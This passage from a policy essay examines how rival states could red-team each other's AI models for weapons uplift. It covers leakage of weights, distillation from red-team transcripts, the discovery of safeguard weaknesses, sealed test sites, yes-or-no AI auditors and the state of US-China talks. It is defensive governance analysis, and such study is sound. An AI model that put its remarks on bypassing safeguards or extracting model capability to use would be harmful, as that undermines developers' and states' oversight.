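Monitoring of this kind would probably miss what A does to a model after the test. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but adding a skill to a finished model can take far less computing power. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. A group of chips too small to build a frontier model may be enough to retrain one on weapons data.

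B's further training of the model during its test gives some protection here. If B's experts trained the model on the best weapons material they had and it still gave no useful help, A's army would need better material or better methods to succeed, though it may have them. A null report from the first three levels of access gives no such protection, because the testers never tried to train the model.

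Checks on the model in use help when A changes the model openly. If A replaces the weights, the fingerprint changes, and an agreement could require a new test before A relies on its old claim. B can't spend four months on every small update, so it might run a short set of its hardest tests on minor versions and a full search on major ones. Major versions can differ greatly, as the Zero Energy results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed.

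#### New tools for an old model

A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights if someone writes better software for it, connects it to a new scientific program or finds a better way to prompt it. Neither a fingerprint nor a count of chips will detect these changes.

For this reason, A and B should keep the tested weights in the guarded room after the testers leave. B could return every six months and test the same weights again with the best tools then available. A second search would take less work than the first because the experts would already know the model, and it would show how quickly the first null report was going out of date. If the model gave no help with weapons in January but did in July, and only the tools had changed, B would have good reason to put an expiry date on its next report.

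## What could the testers take away, and can that be limited?

State B's experts will learn things in the guarded room that State A would rather keep secret. A can probably stop them from taking the model's weights, because a file that size is hard to smuggle out, but it can't stop them from remembering a recipe or a way round the safeguards and telling their government. A also has to choose its precautions carefully, because most of them make the search less likely to find uplift, and a few would make a null report almost worthless.

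### What a hostile team could gain

The most valuable thing the testers could take is a copy of the model's weights. With it, B could run A's best model for its own army and retrain it as it liked, without having paid to develop it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way for rival states to check each other's data centres, and assumes that the inspecting state will try to steal weights, code and training data. That state might send them out through equipment it had installed, or win over an inspector or a guard. Theft of the weights is not a concern for a host that has already published them, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

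A large model file is hard to smuggle out a little at a time. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a tester who smuggled out a megabyte a day would need more than a thousand years to take it all. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold the whole file, so the guards have to search everyone who leaves, and the machine shouldn't have anywhere to plug in a card.

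B could also train its own cheaper model on the answers from A's model, which developers call distillation. Governments already argue about this practice, and it prompted American talk of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in 2026.

A customer's account is enough to copy a model this way, even without a testing agreement. But a red team would collect far more material than most customers. If B's experts make 3,000 attempts at a cyberattack and allow 100 million tokens for each, the higher limit in AISI's tests, the model could read and write up to 300 billion tokens. Many of those tokens would show how a very good model works through hard problems. B can train a copy on this material only if it gets the material out of the room.

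Testers who get past the safeguards learn where the safeguards are weak. If the testers tell A, its developers can fix the weakness. If they don't, B has a secret way around the filters of a widely used product, and perhaps of similar products it never tested. This danger arises mainly with safeguards claims, since tests of an inability claim run with the safeguards off.

The test can also give B weapons knowledge. If A's model explains how to make a dangerous virus, B's virologists will read the explanation. This leak hurts a host that lies about what its model can do more than an honest host, whose model has no such help to give. A host that is unsure what its model can do runs some of the same risk.

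Finally, B would learn how advanced A is. CAISI could already estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models, and B would learn more from months of work on an unreleased model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that a state that wants to build a dangerous ability can use a numerical test of that ability to measure its progress. They judge testing harder for rivals to share than research on verification or common safety procedures, partly because joint tests can give each side privileged access to the other's systems, so a team that came to steal could also tamper with them.

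### The testers have secrets too

A can learn what B knows from B's questions. If B's virologist asks about one obscure step in growing a virus, A learns that B's scientists think the step matters. A can also learn B's elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which some developers then built into their products. If B's experts have found a technique as good, A could use it to improve its own models.

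B may therefore withhold its best questions. Suppose its detection probability, d, would be 0.9 if it used everything it knew, but is 0.6 without its secret material. A null report would then lower a 30% suspicion of uplift to 14.6%, instead of 4.1%. B can allow for what it held back, but State C doesn't know what that was, so it will give the report too much weight.

One solution is to run the questions where A can't read them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this in August. The testers sent their questions into a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed area on the chips described earlier, and the model answered them there. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the testers.

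OpenMined, the charity that wrote PySyft, gives more detail in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, and Google couldn't see the answers. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and Britain's AISI had used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

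The pilot is real progress, but it was a much easier case than rival testing. The testers were friendly, the model was small, and the sealed area was on Google's own cloud. A hostile government might break into the sealed area. This is still a risk with existing AI chips, according to *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that also published Cankaya's design. Larger models are also a problem, because the sealed areas on Nvidia's H100 chips currently suit limited checks on a single chip, and even Llama 4 Maverick needs eight chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

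Another drawback of hiding B's questions from A is that it also hides what B finds. If only B can read the answers, nobody else knows whether the model gave a dangerous one, and B can keep the method of getting it for itself at no risk. This is a serious problem when the tester might want the weapon, though it hardly matters when a Singaporean institute runs a fixed list of questions.

### Access that reassures also exposes

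Coe and Vaynman (2019) study the same problem in arms control in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which examines why states seldom agree to limit their weapons even though arms races are so costly to both sides. They argue that one reason is that inspectors who can look everywhere also see things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could always prove its honesty by giving inspectors that access.

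Any deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating. It must also reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Leaving out the discount on future gains, Coe and Vaynman's model says that cheating doesn't pay if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the cheat loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapons, and c is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.2, S is 5, G is 20 and c is 1, then τ must be at least 0.5.

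Now suppose that monitoring that pushed τ above 0.7 would tempt the inspecting state to attack or to build up its own forces. Any level between 0.5 and 0.7 would support a deal. If the temptation began at 0.4, no level would support one. But if monitoring revealed only whether the inspected state was cheating, the model implies that the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

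Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections it faced in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The spying among the inspectors did not ease that fear. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed the weakness of its forces, while France refused to limit its arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side's spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

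Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and three sets of cases are too few to settle the argument. But the theory fits AI testing well. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian products and close to other secrets, and an AI model is all of these. At the missile plant in Utah, Soviet inspectors could measure a crate without seeing the motor inside, but B's experts have to examine the thing A wants to protect.

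The theory also suggests that some hosts have more to lose than others. Inspecting a private company in a country with a free press exposes less than inspecting a military factory in a closed country. A secretive government may therefore refuse a test of even a harmless model because of what else the testers could learn.

The earlier example of the honest host shows how leaks could prevent a test. That host gained 10 if others believed its claim and lost L through leaks. Suppose L rises in proportion to d, so that the host loses 4 from a search with a d of 0.5 and 7.2 from one with a d of 0.9. Both losses are below 10, so the host accepts either search. If leaks did 50% more damage, the host would lose 10.8 from the second search and refuse it, along with any other search with a d above 0.83. Good protection against leaks lets the host offer a higher d for the same loss.

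#### Daley's cycle

Daley describes how the trade-off can get worse over time. The inspected state fears spying, so it restricts access. The other state then has more doubt, which its politicians, soldiers and officials use to demand more access. This makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software good at spotting violations in the data is also good at spotting secrets. Even a series of bare statements of compliance might show how often a laboratory runs its experiments.

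Daley was writing about limits on computing power, which inspectors could start to check by looking at buildings and electricity supplies. Doubters would have more grounds to dispute a claim about what a model can do, because nobody can rule out that an untried prompt would get a different result.

Daley proposes designing agreements for "filterability". The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to rely only on their promise to ignore what they weren't meant to see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools can make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

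The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as an example, set a similar limit for aerial photography. Members could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft before takeoff or insist on supplying its own. Both sides therefore knew in advance how much detail the pictures would show. A red team can't limit the detail it sees in advance, because it doesn't know which details of an answer will matter.

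Daley mentions recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that filtering would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. An open-ended search for weapons help is harder to filter than a narrow task with a known answer.

### What each protection costs the search

#### A sealed site

The most useful precaution is to run the tests in a building with no connection to the outside. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Both sides watch who goes in and what they touch, and sensors raise an alarm if the computers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. These measures protect the weights and stop B from collecting answers in bulk.

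Working in a sealed room slows B's experts, because they can't look things up online, phone a colleague or download a tool that came out last week. Suppose this halves their speed, and that they would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding uplift in a month. Four months' work then gives a d of 0.75 instead of 0.94, and a null report leaves a 9.7% chance of uplift instead of 2.6%. They could make up the difference by staying for eight months. A should agree, since extra time in the room is one of the easiest things for it to offer.

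How much a test loses by being run offline also depends on the subject. A practice network for cyberattacks works without the internet, but a test of whether a model can find and combine scattered biology papers needs either internet access or a large library that the testers bring with them.

#### Vetted testers

A will want to know who B is sending, and to turn away spies. But the people best able to test whether the model helps with germ weapons have probably worked in B's biodefence laboratories, and A's security service will object to them first. If A can reject any tester it chooses, it can lower d by excluding the best ones, without appearing to obstruct the test.

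A limited veto would be fairer. B might name 30 people for 20 places and let A strike out five, whose professions the final report would record. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch each other, which makes it harder for any one of them to steal anything. But A can't learn from a background check what an honest scientist will remember and repeat at home.

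#### Limits on questions

A cap on the number of questions is easy to enforce, but it greatly weakens the search. In the earlier example of a dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts, a cap of 300 attempts would cut the chance of seeing it from 95% to 26%. If the testers found nothing in 300 attempts, someone who had thought it 30% likely that the model gives such answers would lower that estimate only to 24%.

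*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies the related problem of whether a model will give away a secret. It distinguishes finding one prompt that makes the model leak from certifying that every prompt in a declared set is safe. A limited search can find such a prompt, but it can also miss leaks that a complete check would catch.

A cap makes sense if B tests over the internet, because B could save every answer and use them to train a copy of the model. In a sealed building, B can't take answers out in bulk, so a cap would restrict B's testing without further protecting A from copying.

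#### Destroying the records

Host states like the idea of destroying everything at the end, and Daley's warning about what better tools could extract from stored data supports doing so. Destruction doesn't affect the search that has just ended, but afterwards no panel could replay a disputed find, and B's next team would have to start again.

A compromise would be to leave the records in the building, locked so that opening them takes a key from each side, and destroy them on an agreed date. B could take home a fingerprint of each record to check later that nobody has changed the record. Similarly, in Cankaya's design, the inspecting state holds the fingerprints and the host holds the data.

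#### Joint custody of finds

If B's experts discover a dangerous method, the two sides could also lock the written version in a safe that neither can open alone. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse, and the same rule would suit opening the safe.

But if B has to declare a find before it goes into the safe, B can hide the find by not declaring it. It would be better for the machine to lock up every transcript automatically. A panel could then open a random sample to look for finds that B hadn't reported. If B's experts had used a hidden method in 20 transcripts and the panel opened 5% of the total, it would have a 64% chance of opening at least one of the 20, which is enough to make hiding risky. But the panel would also read some of B's secret questions, which the locks were supposed to prevent. One solution is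 to have a machine read the sample instead.

### Machines that answer only yes or no

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. Inspectors can confirm that a warhead is genuine by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. The scientists therefore proposed an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspectors only a green or a red light.

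Such machines have proved hard to build because both sides have to trust the electronics. The host fears that the machine secretly records more than it shows, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the light. Cankaya says researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for this purpose, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya proposes that each state bring its own computer into the sealed building, so that nobody has to find one machine that everybody trusts. Both computers would receive the same data, and a result could leave only if both computers produced it. The two sides would have to trust only simple parts with no computing in them, such as a glass splitter that sends the same beam of light down two fibres. Either side can check the splitter with a microscope.

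For AI, the yes or no can come from another model. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor runs in a sealed area on a chip, reads confidential data and answers only true or false. A cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session, where one bit is a single yes-or-no answer. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick total about 3.2 trillion bits, so nobody could steal them this way. An auditor like this could read B's locked transcripts and report only whether they contain a dangerous answer that B left out. One version of the system sends some of the data to the company that supplies the auditing model, and neither state would accept that.

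The number of bits leaked doesn't measure their value. Whether A's next model is a year ahead of B's is a single bit, but it would be very valuable to B. Small leaks also add up. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds that even accurate transcripts can gradually reveal what one side meant to hide, and that a session ending early can reveal information too. It suggests restricting who sees the transcripts, how long the exchanges last and how precise the reports are, but warns that each restriction may also make the results less accurate.

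Mathematical proofs could eventually replace some of these measures. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether someone can check an AI's conclusion without seeing the confidential data behind it. In one example, a possible business partner checks a claim about a new drug without learning the molecule's structure. Earlier results show a limit on how quickly anyone can check some calculations of this kind, even when nothing is secret. A proof would also cover only the questions that B asked.

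#### Where to put the filter

Like the pass-or-fail display discussed earlier, a yes-or-no device does the most damage when placed between the testers and the model. It does much less at the building's exit, where it controls only what leaves and the testers can still see everything inside.

Human testers would still remember what they saw, but B could avoid this by sending software instead. B's experts would write instructions and questions at home, and an AI model would carry out the search, reading the full answers and learning from its failures. At the end, both sides would watch as the machine's memory was erased. B could use an open-weight model to avoid risking its own best one on A's territory. The software might miss things that human experts would have found, and B could estimate how much in advance by trying both on practice models with planted abilities. Software may already be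 good enough to test for help with cyberattacks, but in biology B would probably still want its virologists to take part in person.

### From arrival to verdict

The table follows one possible test of an inability claim, with human testers and the filter at the exit. Much of the test's equipment comes from Cankaya's design, which checks what data centres compute and doesn't involve red teams.

| Step | What happens | What can still escape |
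|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | A loads the fingerprinted weights, without safeguards, onto machines in a building that both sides guard | A could hide cameras or microphones to learn B's methods |
| 2. Arrival | Guards search B's experts; their questions and software enter through a link that carries data only inwards | A could copy B's files if they leave B's sight; B's software could contain hidden code |
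| 3. Search | The experts question, equip and retrain the model and see its full answers; the machine locks up every transcript | Anything the experts learn and remember |
| 4. Going home each night | Guards search for notes and memory cards | Memories; anything that a bribed guard lets through |
| 5. Checking a find | Each side's computer replays the method; a panel judges whether the answer is useful | B's method, to the panel and perhaps to A |
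| 6. Releasing the verdict | Both computers check that the message has the agreed form, and A's equipment sends it on | The verdict itself, and one bit for each deliberate fault |
| 7. Closing | The machines erase their working memory; weights and locked records stay under joint guard | The records, if someone later breaks the locks |

The sixth step has the most elaborate defences. B's computer could hide information in the timing of its message, or in tiny variations in the light that carries it. A's equipment therefore receives the message and sends out a fresh copy at a time A chooses. B gets a copy of what A sent, so it can confirm that A didn't alter the wording.

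B could still cause a fault on purpose. If B makes its computer disagree with A's, no message leaves, and B's government learns something from the silence. Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on an acceptable number of faults and investigating if there are more. The verdict itself can fit in 20 bits, with a yes or no for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber uplift at each of five levels of effort.

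The computers can cross-check a find by replaying it, but if B reports finding nothing, they can confirm only that B sent a properly worded message. The locked transcripts matter more in that case because they are the only evidence of how hard B looked.

Nobody has built such a system. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks other engineers to find its faults. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* argued in 2023 that states would have to develop secure, affordable methods of this kind before they needed them.

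Even if all the equipment worked, B's experts could still talk freely to their own government. How much this harms A depends on whether its claim is true. If the model can't help with weapons, the experts will have learned no recipes from it, and because the safeguards are off during the test, they won't have learned how to get around them either. They can still report how good the model is at everything else. B already knows most of that if the model is on sale, so an honest host risks much less by submitting a released model than a secret one.

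## Which forms of rival testing could governments accept?

No government seems to have publicly invited a rival's experts to check if its AI models can help with weapons. Whether one ever does will depend partly on who does the testing and where. A test that satisfies State B may reveal more than State A will accept, or give State C no reason to believe the result.

### Five ways to arrange a test

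The main options are:

1. B's government sends its own team to A's premises.
2. B names experts, such as university virologists or private hackers, and A approves them.
3. Experts from A and B work as one team and share what they find.
4. A neutral body puts B's questions to the model without showing them to A, while an observer from B watches.
5. The test takes place in a third country that both states accept.

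The table applies to tests in which the safeguards are off and every team has enough time and computing power. "Strength of the signal" means how much B can learn from A's consent before the test starts.

| Design | Search effort | Strength of the signal | Leakage | Credibility to third states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's government team | High: B's weapons scientists want a find and can use all they know | Strong: a lying host would expect to get caught | High: the team may include spies, and everyone on it reports home | Low: B can hide a find or invent one |
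| Experts B names and A approves | Fairly high, but lower if A rejects the best weapons specialists | Medium: a lying host can use its veto to weaken the test | Medium: A can turn away known spies, but honest experts also remember what they see | Low to medium: the experts have reputations to protect, but B can put pressure on them |
| Mixed team | Medium: B's experts will hold back their best methods in front of A's | Medium: the search is weaker, but A can't easily deny a find that its own people saw | Medium: each side also learns how the other works | Medium: B can't invent a find alone, but A and B may agree to hide one |
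| Neutral body | Lowest: the staff have less at stake, and B may not trust them with its best questions | Weak to medium: a lying host is more likely to pass, but other states would believe a find | Low: B's observer sees little of the model | High: the staff gain nothing from a false report |
| Third country | Depends on the team, but A can't supply slow machines | Strong: A gives up control of the building | High: the weights leave A's territory | Depends on the team; local officials can confirm the test conditions but not a null report |

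B and C would often prefer different designs. In the earlier example of a hostile team that hides half its finds, a null report left C with a 19.1% chance of uplift. B knows whether its team found anything, and if it found nothing, B's own estimate is 4.1%. If a neutral body reports everything but has a detection probability of only 0.6, a null report leaves both B and C with an estimate of 14.6%. A should therefore accept B's team if it mainly wants to calm B, and choose the neutral body if it wants to sell the model to C.

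The neutral body's weaker search also makes A's consent less informative. With the earlier payoffs, but the loss from leaks cut from 4 to 1, a lying host refuses only if the detection probability is above 0.45. But more states would believe a neutral body's finding, so getting caught would probably hurt the host more. If the penalty for getting caught were 20 instead of 10, the cut-off would fall to 0.3.

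A testing team drawn from two rival states needs at least one member from a third country, because the two rivals can share an interest in hiding a dangerous finding from other countries.

Testing in a third country removes B's worry that A has tampered with the test room. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data. A neutral country would be a natural place for one. Singapore might suit, since its AI Safety Institute has already helped test a Google model without either side seeing the other's secrets. But A would have to trust the local guards, and a small country may find it hard to resist pressure from a powerful ally.

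The best arrangement is probably a combination in which experts named by B search, the machine securely stores every transcript, and a neutral panel reruns the reported findings and checks a sample of transcripts for any findings B left out. This preserves most of B's motivation and gives C some reason to believe the result, but it is also the most complicated arrangement to negotiate.

### Has anyone proposed hostile testing?

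Public proposals mostly call for joint work or for exchanging methods, and hostile testing seems to have no prominent advocate. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing comes closest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) points out that arms control regimes assumed states might cheat, and says checks on AI must be "no less adversarial". These checks would take place before a model's release and cover its ability to write attack code and spread dangerous knowledge. But Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, under rules the rivals design together, and without exposing weights. This proposal is much closer to the neutral body than to a team of B's hackers.

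Chinese and Western researchers have also jointly written *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and describes approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Oversight could in principle include a rival's red team, though the paper's abstract doesn't mention one.

Daniel Castro recommended "red-team testing" in China Daily in November 2025. According to a summary by ITIF, the Washington think tank where he works, the testing would accompany joint research and incident reporting, and would help both countries avoid accidents and duplicated work. His testers would be colleagues working on a common problem, so they would have no particular reason to keep searching after a friendly tester would have stopped.

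Other American authors want the two governments to compare testing methods without testing each other's models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggests exchanging the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution), want a regular exchange between technical experts that is "not a negotiation at all". They would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive".

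Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because it wanted to, whatever the other did, and binding agreements would be a bonus. He would refuse the deal if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for American chips.

IFP, another American think tank, goes a little further and recommends using the US–China dialogue both to draft guidelines and to "prepare verification measures".

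These authors are looking for something that two governments that distrust each other might agree to soon, so their silence about hostile testing doesn't mean they have considered and rejected it. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides might discuss red lines and limits on releases once they have built some trust. Dong thinks this order is wrong, because Cold War arms control went ahead without trust.

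### The case for sharing less

Some American analysts think even exchanging test methods could be a mistake. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has also led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

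RAND also worries that a safer model is more useful. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches. It didn't share the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. More reliable AI might similarly encourage China's armed forces to use it in riskier ways.

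RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these things anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It would prefer the two countries to discuss risk management, incident reporting and which abilities should count as red lines.

Sheehan shares RAND's concern about test methods, but he'd accept some leakage. He thinks, for example, that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If technical exchanges look too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing.

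RAND's argument about test methods is weaker against rival testing than against the exchanges most authors prefer. If B's experts bring their own questions and A can't read them, neither side teaches the other how to measure a dangerous ability. A separate objection is that B learns a lot about A's model.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about testing, but their public statements don't mention testing each other's models.

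After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments confirmed that they would hold talks on AI. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the first session took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

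At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and planned another session in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

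Bessent went further in a speech on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing rival testing, but it concerns methods, which a government can explain without giving anyone else access to its models.

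Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation while Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

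The summit's most concrete result concerned the military use of AI, not whether models help people build weapons. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither AsiaOne's nor BigGo Finance's account of the summit mentions either side testing the other's models, or describes the dialogue session planned for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

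### What stands in the way

#### Export controls

The American government has recently treated foreign access to the country's best AI models as a danger in itself. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A government that kept most Americans from using Mythos 5 would be unlikely to let a Chinese red team test it.

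Testing in a third country wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, so a neutral test centre with American chips and Chinese testers might well need an exemption.

The administration made these restrictions and could presumably make exceptions to them, so they reflect what it wants more than they legally constrain it. However, some members of Congress want tougher limits, and if Congress wrote those into law, a president would find it harder to allow a test.

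#### Private owners

The earlier calculations treated the host as a single actor that gained 10 from being believed and lost 4 through leaks. In the United States, the government would get most of the gain and the developer would bear most of the loss. A test with a net gain of 6 for the country would leave the developer 4 worse off, so the developer would refuse unless the government paid or forced it to agree.

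The June order showed that Washington can stop a company from sharing a model with foreigners, but forcing a company to give them access would be much more contentious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Other companies might react as angrily as Pfizer did to Russian visitors in 1994, although a developer that wants to sell its model in State C might volunteer.

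Beijing may find it easier to make its companies cooperate. Sheehan says China already requires models to be registered and tested, though officials originally designed the system to control information online. Using it to admit American testers would still be a big step.

#### Security services

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies. An official who believes this will object to giving a Chinese government team months with a closed model, even if guards carefully search everyone at the door.

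China's security services would have their own reasons to object. To test a model for help with germ weapons, Beijing would have to send experts on germs, and American intelligence would want to recruit them. The Soviet scientist Ken Alibek defected to the United States after inspecting sites there. A state that fears defections may send loyal officials who know less. If they found nothing, their report would be weaker evidence that the model gives no help.

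#### Finding and paying the testers

Both governments would need people who can test a model properly, and diplomats can't do that work. At US–China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that people usually treat the talks as a problem of strategy and trust, and warns that they could produce "a channel rather than a process". A channel is enough for governments to contact each other, but testing a model requires an agency with staff, computers and authority over the companies.

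Recruitment is harder because AI companies can pay good engineers far more than most governments do. An engineer who has spent four months with a rival's best closed model would be especially valuable to a developer at home. A would therefore want B's testers to stay out of the industry for some years afterwards, and B would have to compensate them. B could pay a bonus for each finding a panel confirms. This would encourage testers to keep looking, but those who honestly reported finding nothing would be paid the least.

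### An unequal bargain

The United States would currently give up more than China in a reciprocal test, even though the exchange sounds fair. If each country let the other test one of its leading models, China would gain access to a closed model, while the United States would gain little because it already tests China's open models.

Suppose Washington and Beijing are considering a deal to test each other's models, and each values being believed at 3. Washington puts the harm from leaks at 4 and gains nothing from the right to test a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it would lose 1 overall and refuses. Beijing would lose almost nothing from leaks about a model that is already public, and it values access to a closed American model at 3, so it would gain about 6.

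China could make the exchange more equal by offering something it doesn't publish. It might let American testers examine its models before release, or show them training records and unreleased models. If Washington valued early access at 2, its total gain would be 5, enough to offset the loss from leaks. This access would also put Chinese developers' secrets at risk.

Sheehan and the Brookings paper both recommend keeping export controls out of the talks, although chips are the obvious thing for Washington to demand or offer in such a bargain.

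China has more to lose from a bad result because its developers often publish their models' weights. If the rival state's experts find that a closed model gives dangerous help, its developer can tighten the filters or withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A developer can't recall copies of weights it has published, and it can't convincingly claim that safeguards will prevent the help, because users can train the refusals away. Chinese developers would therefore worry most about what the experts find, while American developers would worry most about the visit itself.

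According to Dong, the Chinese government sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models and can't separate it from those companies' interests, while the US government sees open safety pledges that nobody outside has checked. A reciprocal test could address both complaints, but only if each side's testers had similar access.

### A small first step

The two governments could begin by testing the same two older models, with weights that are already public, so neither government would have to grant any access. They could choose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Chinese model of similar age. CAISI could test both on American computers while the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested both in China. The two institutions could exchange reports on the same day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

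This would fit Bessent's promise to exchange best practices, because each team could see what the other found using its own methods. It would also fit China's public support for the talks, which it has called an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Neither side has said it would accept such an exercise, but these statements don't rule it out.

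The overlap between the two reports would also show roughly how much both teams had missed. Suppose the Americans find 12 weaknesses in a model, the Chinese find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The Americans found 6 of the 10 on the Chinese list, so they probably found about 60% of all the weaknesses, which implies a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. This method assumes that they searched independently. If both tried the same obvious tricks, the overlap would be too large and the estimate of what they missed would be too low. The estimate could also be too high if one team hid some of the weaknesses it found.

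The teams could start by testing for ways around the safeguards and leave biology until later, to avoid publishing anything useful to a terrorist. RAND would presumably still worry about any exchange of cyber tests, so the reports could describe each weakness without including the questions that exposed it.

The next step would be to test an old closed model. Washington would have to permit Chinese access, which its present position does not allow, and a company would have to agree. The least risky choice would be a closed model whose abilities published models have already matched. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, so China would gain little hacking ability by stealing Opus 4.6. Anthropic might still object if its newer models use some of the same design secrets. It could reduce that risk by keeping the weights in a sealed area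 on its own computers, as Google did in its August pilot, and letting the Chinese team send in questions. In return, American testers could examine a Chinese model that its developer had not yet published.
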